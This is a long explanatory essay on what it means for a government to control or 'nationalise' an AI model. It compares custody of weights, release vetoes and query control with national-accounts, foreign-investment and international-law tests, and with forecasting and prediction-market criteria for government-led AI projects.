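# When does a government control an AI model? Queries, contractors, national laboratories and vetoes as tests of nationalisation

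## What does it mean to say that a government controls an AI model?

Government control of an AI model means a state's power to decide how the model is made, who may use it and for what. Most public argument about it uses an older word, "nationalisation", long applied to the takeover of railways, mines and banks. The argument intensified in 2026. Early that year the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic fell out over military uses of Anthropic's models, and in June the US Department of Commerce restricted who could use two of them. Neither department bought or seized the company. According to the essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review, the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and the more precise questions concern custody of a model, authority to release it, conditions of access, and who makes the final decision.

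### Weights, training and queries

An AI model contains layers of small processing units that pass signals to one another, and its weights are the numbers that give the strength of every connection between those units. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output in response to inputs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on states' access to AI. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, but running the model takes a good deal of specialised hardware.

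The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts worked on, describes how a developer builds an AI model. The developer first gathers and cleans data, then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, with an algorithm adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, which needs less computing power, the developer adapts the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The developer then combines the model with other software to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window and web access. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, but anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave the filter off because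 it is not part of the weights.

Deployment means making the system available, inside the company or to outsiders. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back, but the weights stay on those computers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A query is one request to a model, from a single question to a long task given to an agent (a model with tools, such as a web browser, that works through many steps with little supervision). Running a query is called inference. It requires the model's weights and chips to run them on, and it happens only if nobody who can block the query does so. Different parties can hold the weights, the chips and the power to block, which is largely why the question "who controls the model?" often can't be answered by naming one party.

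### The company, the model and the copy

A factory is in one place under one management, so a government that takes it over takes it away from whoever ran it. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so two holders can then run the same model without each other's permission.

This happens openly whenever a developer publishes weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit that network defenders can inspect such models, adapt them and run them on their own infrastructure, but according to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Weights may also be stolen. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from US companies, and so has fuller access to the leading models than the US government has.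 He does not claim to have established this, but the scenario is coherent because a model can be copied, and it would not be coherent for a steelworks.

Copies of a model can also diverge. NTIA distinguishes between the weights from pre-training, those a developer saves at checkpoints, and those of fine-tuned versions. A ministry that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own files ends up with weights that nobody else holds, and we can't tell from the model's name alone whether it is still "the same model".

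A government can control a company, a model, or one copy of a model, and "nationalisation" covers all three. Control of a company extends to its budget, its staff and its future models. Control of a model extends to every copy that the developer serves, but may not affect the rest of the business. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful Claude models stayed available when the Commerce Department acted against the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A defence ministry that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre has complete control of that copy, but none over the developer or anyone else who downloaded the same file.

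Getting one of these does not give a government the others. A state that bought an AI company outright could not take back the weights that the company had already published. Khanna (2026) makes a version of this point in *Who should own AI?*, a newspaper column against nationalisation, arguing that inspectors can fence and guard uranium, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders. This argument seems right for published weights but is weaker for closed ones, which are held in a limited number of data centres behind a company's security. Khanna also grants that the case for state control is strongest for the most capable models.

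### Ownership and control

Ownership is a legal claim to a thing and usually to the income from it. Control is the ability to decide what happens to the thing. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments could take small non-voting stakes in AI firms and hold them through a public fund. A government with such a stake would own part of the firm and share in its profits, but the stake would not let it stop any query. Kalash intends this limit because he does not want the state to direct what models output.

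On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. A US official confirmed that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's chronology, a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and the company's foreign staff for the more specialised model, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. The government used export-control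 law to impose these restrictions and did not need a share in the company.

In June the government had a veto, or negative control, which is the power to prevent something without the power to make it happen alone. The letter could keep people away from the models, but it did not entitle any official to query Mythos, take the weights or order a new training run. Those powers would have been positive control. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim draws the same contrast between publicly held non-voting stock and "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

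Control without ownership may well be the usual pattern for technologies with military uses. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments took different paths with nuclear technology and space launch but ended up controlling the strategic applications rather than owning the underlying science. The argument rests on two precedents, and the paper concedes that model weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours.

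### The decisions that make up control

If control means deciding, it helps to list the decisions. Different bodies can hold different ones, and did in 2026.

- Starting and stopping training. In late 2026 this lay with the developers. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should have authority to block training or releases, as Axios reported in a text that appears as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).
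- Holding the weights, which includes deciding who else gets a copy and how well to guard it.
- Choosing users. The June order bore directly on this decision. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that some of Anthropic's main rivals have agreed to let the government approve or refuse the customers for their strongest models.
- Choosing queries, meaning what the permitted users may ask for. A contract can settle this in words and a filter can settle it in software. Anthropic supplied its models for national-security work with two exclusions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the quarrel with the Department of War was over whether a supplier could keep such exclusions.
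- Changing the model, by further training or by altering the software around it. The guardrails that Anthropic tightened before Fable returned belong here. The company made the change, though with a government restriction hanging over it, and it is hard to say from outside whose decision that really was.
- Withdrawing the model. For a closed model the developer can do this in an evening. For an open-weight model nobody can do it at all.

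Some of these decisions matter more than others. Whoever holds a copy of the weights, and has the chips to run it, can in practice make most of the other decisions about that copy: who uses it, for what, in which version, and when to turn it off. A contract may forbid some of this, but the developer then has to detect a breach and enforce the terms, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can simply refuse. Holding a copy gives no say over whether the developer trains a successor, and it gives little control of any kind without enough computing power.

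The company and the government are not always the only candidates for control of a model. In The Cairo Review's account of the June episode, Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable's safeguards, and cloud companies, AI developers, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision together. The essay concludes that it remains unclear who has the authority to release, delay, restrict or modify a leading model.

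### What writers mean by "nationalisation"

Commentators in 2026 used the word "nationalisation" for quite different items on this list, and some used it for things not on the list. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes a "hard" form, outright government ownership, from a "soft" form, equity stakes or schemes for sharing the companies' wealth. Both definitions depend on who owns or profits, so the June order would meet neither, although it took two models away from all their users.

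Kalash uses a much broader definition, which includes equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing, export controls, the allocation of computing power, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes. He concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. He is right that these things tie companies to the state, but a subsidy does not by itself let the government decide anything about a model. Under so broad a definition, almost any country with an industrial policy would seem to qualify.

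Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, uses "nationalisation" to mean seizing the AI companies without compensation. When he republished the column, which first ran in Zeteo, he added an introduction because commenters on Instagram had taken his call for nationalisation as a call for a bailout. One of them cited the large sums that France paid to industry for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

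Khanna thinks the question "should AI be nationalised" is too blunt to answer. In the version published in The Business Times, he asks "nationalise what, exactly, and how much?" and separates the large general models from the chips and data centres beneath them and from the many firms that build applications on top. Because his layers divide the industry but not control of a given model, someone who accepted his answer (the top layer, cautiously) would still have to say which decisions the state should take over there.

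If someone had asked in July 2026 whether the United States was nationalising its AI companies, Kalash would therefore have said yes. Under Ackerman's definition the answer was no, and under R Street's it was roughly that officials had talked about it. The Cairo Review says that soft nationalisation was under way and that hard nationalisation remained an option for a crisis. It uses "soft" more broadly than R Street does, to cover reporting rules, government purchasing and classified deployment at companies that stay in private hands. This usage sorts cases better because it does not make control depend on owning shares. Under this usage, hard nationalisation means that the government owns a majority of an AI company or comprehensively directs it. Soft nationalisation means that government control grows through contracts, rules, reviews and security requirements while ownership stays private.

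### Who needs a definition

This looseness may not matter much in a newspaper argument, but it matters more to forecasters. A question about whether a government will nationalise an AI company by a certain date must resolve to yes or no, and Kalash and Ackerman would resolve it differently on the same facts. Contracting officials need to know which decisions a contract entitles an agency to make. When Anthropic switched its models off in June, government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, without any contractual remedy. Courts may have to decide whether a model's operator acted for itself or for the state before they can decide who is liable for the damage.

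Treaty negotiators may face the hardest version of this question. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. If such a pact bound each state for the models it controls, negotiators would have to specify whether those include a private company's model over which the government has only a veto, or a copy of a foreign model running on a ministry's own servers.

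## How do law and official statistics already test for government control?

Governments and courts had tests for government control long before AI models existed. Statisticians use them to decide which companies belong in the public sector, officials who screen foreign investment use them to decide who could steer a company, and judges use them to decide when a company's conduct counts as the state's. The tests apply to companies or to conduct, not to models. But writing them meant settling some questions that the argument about nationalisation mostly leaves open, such as whether a power counts when nobody has used it.

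Suppose a private American AI company with no government shareholders sells 70% of its services to the US government and the rest to ordinary businesses. The government contract lets officials block the release of any new model, but they have never used this power. Whether the government controls this company depends largely on the test.

### The national accounts

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for calculating GDP, public debt and similar figures. It requires countries to assign every company to the public or private sector. A draft chapter of the 2025 edition, the United Nations' *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, defines control as the ability to determine a corporation's "general corporate policy", meaning the key financial and operating policies behind its strategic objectives. It lists eight indicators of government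 control.

| Indicator | How much it can establish | What a statistician would ask about an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | Normally control by itself | Do the shares of all public bodies, added together, outvote everyone else? |
| Board | Likely control by itself | Can the government appoint or remove most of the directors? |
| Key personnel | May be decisive where control of the board is weak | Who picks the chief executive and the finance director? |
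| Key committees | Could be control if public members form a majority | Who sits on the committee that sets the main policies? |
| Golden share, or option to buy shares | Not control by itself | Does it let the government set general policy in circumstances that exist now? |
| Regulation | Could be control if it effectively dictates how the company does business | Do the rules bind every developer, or do they run this one? |
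| Dominant customer | Implies control if public influence prevents the company from taking other clients | Could the company sell to someone else? |
| Government lending | May indicate control if the conditions go beyond a bank's, or if nobody else would lend | What did the government ask for in return for financing the data centre? |

One indicator may be enough to establish control, or several weaker ones may establish it together. The SNA assigns no weights or points to the indicators. Statisticians should judge them all together, and judge similar cases similarly.

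The dominant-customer indicator is harder to meet than its name suggests. According to the United Nations text, there is clear scope for dominant influence if a company sells everything to public bodies, but even a minority of private customers usually implies that the company makes some decisions independently. With 70% of its sales going to public bodies, our AI company would probably stay in the private sector. The text also treats a company as independent if it can freely refuse to deal with the government. This seems right for a company with plenty of other buyers, but less convincing for one that would go bankrupt without the government contract, even though it is formally just as free to refuse.

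The veto over releases resembles a golden share. A power to block products is not obviously a power to set general policy, but it might come close if a company's whole business is one line of models. The source of the veto also matters in official statistics, because laws that apply to a whole industry do not count as control of the companies in it. A release veto that Congress imposed on every AI developer would therefore be weaker evidence of control than the same veto in one company's contract.

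Control in this sense also does not extend to daily operations or technical judgements. In the SNA's example, a government may set the airworthiness criteria for a corporation that certifies aircraft without controlling the decision on any particular aircraft. The test therefore depends little on who chooses a model's queries, and a government could choose most of them without the company becoming part of the public sector.

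The 2025 edition changes little of this. It keeps the eight indicators from the 2008 edition, and the draft rewords the passage on golden shares without changing its meaning. The draft also adds a simple rule that private investors control a company if they hold more than 50% of the votes, while the longer list still applies to governments. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) without a vote in June 2025. According to the abstract of the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), the new edition keeps the basic framework of the old one.

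Another draft chapter, the United Nations' *General government and the public sector*, gives a separate list of five indicators for non-profit institutions, which matters because some AI developers began as non-profits. The indicators are who appoints the officers, what else the founding documents provide, contractual agreements, how much of the money comes from government, and who bears the risk.

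Once statisticians find that the government controls a body, they check whether it sells its output at market prices. They class it as a public corporation if it does and as part of the government if it doesn't. A market producer's sales should normally cover at least half of its production costs over several years. According to the IMF, the 2025 edition counts more costs in this test, including a net return to capital. AI developers use a lot of capital, so statisticians could well class a government-controlled laboratory with modest sales as part of the government.

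### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses for risks to national security. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines control for these reviews as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business, "whether or not exercised". The power may come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement to act together, or any other means.

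The rule lists ten such matters and extends to others of similar importance. They include selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, approving the operating budget, choosing new lines of business, setting policy on non-public technical information, and hiring or dismissing people with access to critical technology. Several apply easily to an AI developer. The information policy would cover who may copy a model's weights, and whoever approves the budget can usually decide whether a large training run goes ahead.

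A small shareholding can be enough for control. In the rule's worked examples, a foreign company that buys 9% of a business's shares controls it if the company also acquires vetoes over important matters, such as the dismissal of senior executives. So does one with 7% and the right to terminate the business's significant contracts. But an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are certain standard protections. Nor does an investor with 20% that has signed an irrevocable agreement fully preventing it from controlling the business. The rule counts powers "whether or not exercised", but this last example shows that it does not count powers the holder has permanently given up.

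Those standard protections are the six minority rights that do not in themselves confer control. A minority investor may:

- prevent the sale or pledge of all or substantially all of the assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy;
- prevent contracts between the business and its majority investors;
- prevent the business from guaranteeing those investors' debts;
- buy more shares to keep its percentage when the business issues new ones;
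- prevent changes to the rights of its own class of shares;
- prevent amendments to the founding documents on any of these points.

Several of these rights are vetoes, so the rule does not treat every veto as control. The rights protect an investor from losing its money to the other owners but give it little say in what the business does. The Committee decides case by case whether other protections give an investor control.

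The definition serves to identify foreign control, so the US government could not have control of our AI company under it. But suppose that a foreign government held the same contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.214 Foreign government-controlled transaction* (2014) shows that the rules apply the same idea of control to states as buyers. The release veto would probably be enough. It concerns the company's main products, it comes from a contract, and it is not among the six protections. The purchases would matter less, since a customer who can only stop buying does not decide anything inside the company. (Whether the Committee could review a bare supply contract at all is a separate matter, which depends on what counts as a transaction.)

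The eCFR text also allows several parties to control one business. In its last example, a general partner runs an investment fund, and two limited partners can veto the fund's major investments and choose its representatives on other companies' boards. All three control the fund. In the national accounts, by contrast, a company can belong to only one sector.

### State responsibility in international law

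International lawyers ask about control to determine whether a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Their main text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly took note of the articles that December. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries and armies. Their conduct is the state's conduct, so the state acts when a soldier on duty queries a model, even if a private company owns it. Article 5 covers other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Their conduct counts as the state's when they act in that capacity. If a statute empowered a company to decide asylum claims with its model, Article 5 might cover those decisions, but not the company's consumer chatbot.

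Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons or groups counts as the state's if they in fact carry it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An AI agent is not a person, so a court would presumably look at whoever set it to work. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a company's conduct does not count as the state's merely because the state founded or owns the company.

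Two international courts have disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for a group's acts. The United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group, and helped to select their targets. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even this support did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

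In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser standard for organised armed groups. A state has "overall control" of such a group if it finances and equips the group and also helps with the general planning of its military activity. The state need not order any particular act.

In the Bosnia genocide case in 2007, the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, and it did not find that Serbia had effective control of the operations at Srebrenica. But it accepted that overall control might well be suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict was international, which was the issue the tribunal had faced. On this view, the same relationship between a state and an armed group can count as control for one legal purpose and not for another.

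The AI company's sales to the government and the unused veto would not make its conduct attributable to the United States under Article 8. If officials instructed its staff to use one of its models to break into a foreign network, that operation would be attributable. The effective control test applies to particular operations, so it is closer than the other tests to query control, the power to decide which queries a model runs.

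The veto could still matter where a state has a duty to prevent some harm, because the state may have to answer for failing to use a power that could have helped. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, although the killings were not Serbia's own acts.

### When a corporation is the government

The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, like most of its individual rights, binds the government and not private companies, so American courts sometimes have to decide whether a corporation is part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (Quimbee), Michael Lebron had contracted for a large billboard in Penn Station, subject to review by Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress had created by statute. Amtrak rejected his display, and he sued under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling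 by eight votes to one in February 1995 (Ballotpedia, *Michael A. Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*).

Amtrak's founding statute declared that it was not a government agency. The Court accepted that this declaration settled Amtrak's status under ordinary statutes, but held that Congress could not use it to exempt Amtrak from the Constitution. It held that a corporation is part of the government for the purposes of individual constitutional rights if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Lebron therefore did not have to show that any official had ordered Amtrak to refuse him.

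The Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway where the government also chose most of the directors, but only as a creditor and only until the company had paid off enough of its debt. By the same reasoning, if the government appointed directors to an AI company's board to protect a rescue loan, that would probably not make the company part of the government.

Our AI company plainly fails the *Lebron* test, because private founders created it and its shareholders choose the board. It might fail even if the government bought a majority of the shares, since Congress would still not have created it. A national AI corporation that Congress set up under a presidentially appointed board would pass, regardless of its label in the statute.

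A court can also find that a private company acted for the government in a particular decision, but this is hard to show. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court declined to treat a private school's dismissal of staff as government action, although at least 90% of the school's budget was public money. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, decided the same day, it held that merely approving or going along with a private decision does not make the state responsible for it. So neither the share of sales nor a veto that officials chose not to use would help someone who sued our company for violating the Constitution. If officials did use the veto, blocking the release would be the government's own decision.

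### Why the answers differ

Of the four tests, only the investment rules are likely to lead to a finding of control on these facts, because each test is meant to prevent a different mistake. Statisticians want debt figures that are comparable across countries and years, which would be difficult if a company were reclassified every time a clause was disputed. The Committee has to anticipate what a foreign owner could do later, because the technology might already be gone if it waited until the owner used its power. A court applying Article 8 considers past harm, and it would be harsh to hold a state responsible for that harm merely because it was the wrongdoer's largest customer. The rule in *Lebron* is meant to stop the government from escaping the Constitution by setting up a company to do its work, and that danger is much smaller when the company has private founders.

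A small change to the facts could therefore change the result of one test but not another. If the contract barred the company from taking private customers, a statistician would probably move the company to the public sector, but it would still fail the *Lebron* test. If the parties deleted the veto clause, there would probably no longer be a finding of control under the investment rules, but the national accounts would not change.

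The tests also differ on whether unused powers count as control. Under Article 8, an operation is not attributed to a state that could have directed it but never did. Under *Lebron*, the only unused power that counts is the permanent authority to appoint directors. The United Nations text counts a government's ability to set company policy in normal conditions, even if the government has never used it. It excludes abilities that arise only in exceptional circumstances, such as wars or natural disasters, and counts a golden share with conditional powers only from the date when the conditions exist.

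The phrase "whether or not exercised" in the investment rules is the broadest of these standards. It works partly because it applies to foreign buyers, who cannot pass laws for an American company. A national legislature could in principle give its government power over any company in its territory, and if that possibility counted as unused control, every AI developer would already be under government control. Applying the phrase to an AI developer's own government therefore requires some limit, and the SNA's exclusion of industry-wide laws and exceptional circumstances is probably the best one available.

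## What tests have forecasters written for AI?

Forecasters write their tests in advance, so that people can estimate the probability of an event and later agree on whether it happened. These tests, called resolution criteria, are written rules for deciding whether the answer to a question is yes or no. Several sets now deal with government control of AI, and their writers had AI companies in mind, unlike the writers of the tests that statisticians and judges apply to existing arrangements. Forecasters' probabilities under these criteria range from 3% to 78%. Part of that spread comes from different ideas of control, but a good deal comes from different deadlines, conditions and companies.

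### Deciding on training and acquiring the model

The most careful definition is probably the one in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Under this definition, an AI system comes from a US-government-led project only if the government does two things:

- It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
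- It acquires the final model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

The first condition concerns official authority. Officials do not have to choose the data or the training settings, and a private company may do all the work. The second condition requires the government to have a copy that it can deploy as it sees fit. Rules about how the company deploys its own copy are not enough. The company may keep its copy, so a government can pass the test without exclusive possession of the model.

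Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose two conditions because risks can arise both during a model's development and after its deployment. They describe two imaginary cases that fail the test. In the first, the White House gets a daily report on a leading company's training run and can force it to stop, but the president never intervenes and the company deploys the model. This fails because the government does not acquire the model. In the second, the government has no part in the training, but a law obliges any company whose model has certain characteristics, such as military importance, to share a copy with the government. This fails because the government does not lead the development.

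They add that a combination of the two cases could pass. In the combined case the president still hasn't stopped anything, so the test appears to count an authority over training that nobody has exercised, much as the American rules on foreign investment do. It may also accept a power to stop training as a substitute for a power to start it, since nobody in the White House ordered the training run. A stricter reader could argue that a government with only a veto over training does not decide "whether and when" it happens. The wording allows both readings, and the outcome of a real dispute over the question could well depend on which one is adopted.

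The definition gives only a yes or a no. Anderson-Samways and Delaney rejected alternatives that were either too vague or treated a government-led project as a matter of degree, which would have made it hard to ask people for a probability. That is a good reason for a forecaster but a weaker one for anyone describing an existing arrangement, because a company that nobody in government has ever contacted gets the same "no" as one that must hand over every finished model.

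The AI company from the comparison of legal tests, which has a government contract and is subject to an unused release veto, meets neither condition. It would meet both if the contract also gave officials authority over its training runs and a copy of each finished model. Its shareholders, directors and staff would stay the same, and a statistician might well still classify it as part of the private sector.

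### What the workshop forecast

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used the definition to forecast who will build AIR-10, their name for an AI system that makes the leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, one could test whether a system qualifies by giving some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which group produced them.

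Eleven people took part in a three-hour online workshop, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method that lets a group discuss a question without having to agree on an answer. Each participant first made a private forecast and gave reasons. They then saw one another's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and made a final forecast. The main question was how likely a US-government-led project would be to build and acquire AIR-10, assuming it is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035.

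The average answer was 34%, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, this range ran from 11% to 61%. They also divided the 34% among five forms that such a project might take.

| Form of project | What it means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
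| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily builds the system under a government contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalisation | One private laboratory begins the project and a government laboratory completes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government legally forces one company to build the system | 3% |

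The 4% for nationalisation is the probability that the government takes over one company in the middle of one particular project, which is much narrower than what most people mean by nationalising an AI company. If the government took over a company before the final project began, the result would count as a government laboratory. If it took over two companies and made them work together, the result would count as a consortium. A takeover after training ended would not count at all, though two participants thought a takeover more likely at that stage, once officials had seen very impressive results.

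Some of the reasons for low forecasts also depend on the definition. Four participants expected the government to support the private sector rather than lead, four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan, and three said the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it. This last reason is an argument against a government-led project as IAPS defines it, but not much of one against government control, since a ministry with its own copy of the finished model could deploy it however it liked. Three participants cited national security as a reason for higher forecasts, particularly the possibility that China might match or overtake the United States.

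Participants also forecast which part of the government would be in charge if such a project succeeded. They gave a 46% probability that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions about training and deployment.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. Government-led projects produced 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of US GDP). When the organisers weighted the five groups equally, their statistical tool gave an estimate of 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall forecasts because of the data, but mostly by a little, and the participants' first forecasts still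 closely predicted their last ones (R² = 0.9). The 34% therefore mainly reflects what eleven well-informed people already believed in or before 2025, before the disputes of 2026.

### Half of the important decisions

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, dated 2 September 2024, had used a different definition. Luise, who wrote it under a first name only, was then on the Pivotal Research Fellowship. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Under this definition, the government has control if it can make at least 50% of the important decisions about development and deployment immediately before the first AGI is achieved. The regulatory powers the government held over AI in 2024 did not meet this standard. A joint project with companies or other countries would meet it if the US government had at least half of the decision-making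 power.

Counting decisions allows for shared control, but someone has to choose which decisions matter and how much each one counts. Suppose we count six: training, custody of the weights, users, queries, changes to the model, and its withdrawal. A government that chooses the users, the queries and the date of withdrawal has three of the six, which is enough to count as control. Yet if the developer holds the only copy of the weights, it can in practice refuse to run any of the government's queries. An even split also seems to put both the company and the government in control. The definition is workable for rough historical coding, which is what Luise wanted it for, but two people could easily reach different percentages for the same contract.

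The study applied the test to 27.5 innovations made since the 1880s and put 7.7 of them, or 28%, under US government control. The counts include fractions because some technologies had several developers. The electronic computer, for instance, counts as one-third government-controlled. The share was 35% for the years of the world wars and the Cold War and 19% for the rest. It was 38% for innovations that would cost over a billion dollars today, adjusted for the size of the economy, and 24% for cheaper ones. There were only eight expensive cases, and Luise presents all these rates as exploratory.

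A reader objected to the study's coding. It counts the aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome as free of government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the US government in the Second World War, and the government initiated, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. Luise replied that the labels were imperfect but reasonable approximations, and that the aeroplane's label referred to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they invented it. The reader countered that by this logic AI could never be under government control either, because researchers invented neural networks decades ago with minimal government involvement. Luise answered that nobody knows which step towards AGI will prove crucial, so it is acceptable for the historical cases to mix early and late stages.

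The objection seems right about the aeroplane, at least if the question is who controls a finished technology. A government may have no part in an invention and still direct its production forty years later. Counting both cases fully as government-controlled would raise the rate from 28% to about 35%.

The choice of cases makes a larger difference. Luise took almost all of the labels from unpublished research by Anderson-Samways, and used the same three kinds of technology that appear in the IAPS study as general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use. But the IAPS study's shares for those kinds are 40%, 63% and 57%, all well above Luise's 28%. One likely reason is that the IAPS study leaves out innovations that were not purely American, such as the automobile, which Luise includes as a case without US government control. The US government could hardly have led a project in nineteenth-century Germany,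 so including such cases lowers the rate without showing much about how the government treats inventions at home.

### The markets' criteria

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold users bet mostly with play money and Kalshi users with real money. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without trading.

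Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the longest checklist. Hard nationalisation requires the federal government to acquire majority ownership and voting rights, or to exercise comprehensive control. Comprehensive control has four signs, most of which should be present: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves the executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the company's products. None of these signs directly concerns who decides on a training run or a query.

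For soft nationalisation, the government must meet at least one condition in two of three groups:

- Management: permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, two or more voting board seats for government appointees, or federal approval of executive appointments.
- Operations: licences for large training runs or permits for large amounts of computing power; advance approval of contracts above $10 million a year, of foreign customers, or of deployment to government or military customers; security clearances for certain researchers; unusually strict cybersecurity rules; or sharing research with federal agencies before publication.
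- Finance: special shares with a veto over major decisions, more than 25% of the voting shares, or a profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing.

The Commerce Department's licensing order to Anthropic in June 2026 seems to meet the condition about foreign customers, which covers one group, operational controls. Anthropic would have counted as softly nationalised if the government had also put two voting directors on its board, but not if it had only added more operational controls. The grouping prevents many similar rules from counting as nationalisation, but it also means that officials could license every training run and approve every large customer without meeting the test. The list also has no condition for a contract that lets officials block a model's release, although such a contract gives them more say over the model than a 26% shareholding might.

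Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* instead requires "direct managerial authority" over the company or its major technologies. This authority must be dominant but need not be complete. OpenAI's own decision to work with the government does not count. The government's use of OpenAI's models as a client or under a special contract does not count either, because "access =/= managerial authority". A board with a majority of government officers would count, and so would credible reports that officials consistently direct the chief executive's major decisions or successfully press for them.

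This market also counts some cases in which the government gains no say over the company. The answer would be yes if an agency such as the NSA directly copied OpenAI's technology. That is hard to reconcile with another rule, that control of a technology should be "somewhat exclusive", because OpenAI would still have the original. The answer would also be yes if the government forcibly shut OpenAI down, even if no official had ever held formal authority inside the company. A veto can therefore count as control under this test if the government uses it to close the whole business.

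This market differs most clearly from the IAPS study in its rule about voluntary work. If OpenAI freely signed a contract letting officials decide when to train a model and then receive a copy, the arrangement would meet the IAPS conditions, but the market's answer would probably still be no. Compulsion could change that answer. On a parallel Manifold question, *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, a trader asked whether it would count if the government forced Anthropic into a federal project to train a superhuman system. The question's creator leaned towards yes, because compelling a company to work on a national project sounded like direct managerial authority.

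A third approach, used in Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, is to check whether leading news networks or the government describe an event as a nationalisation. The market also resolves yes if the government creates a project that becomes the country's leading AI laboratory. A relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors does not count. Criteria based on such descriptions are easy to check, but they partly measure how journalists use the word. Commentators already use "nationalisation" loosely, so this market could resolve yes on an arrangement that left every decision about the model with the company.

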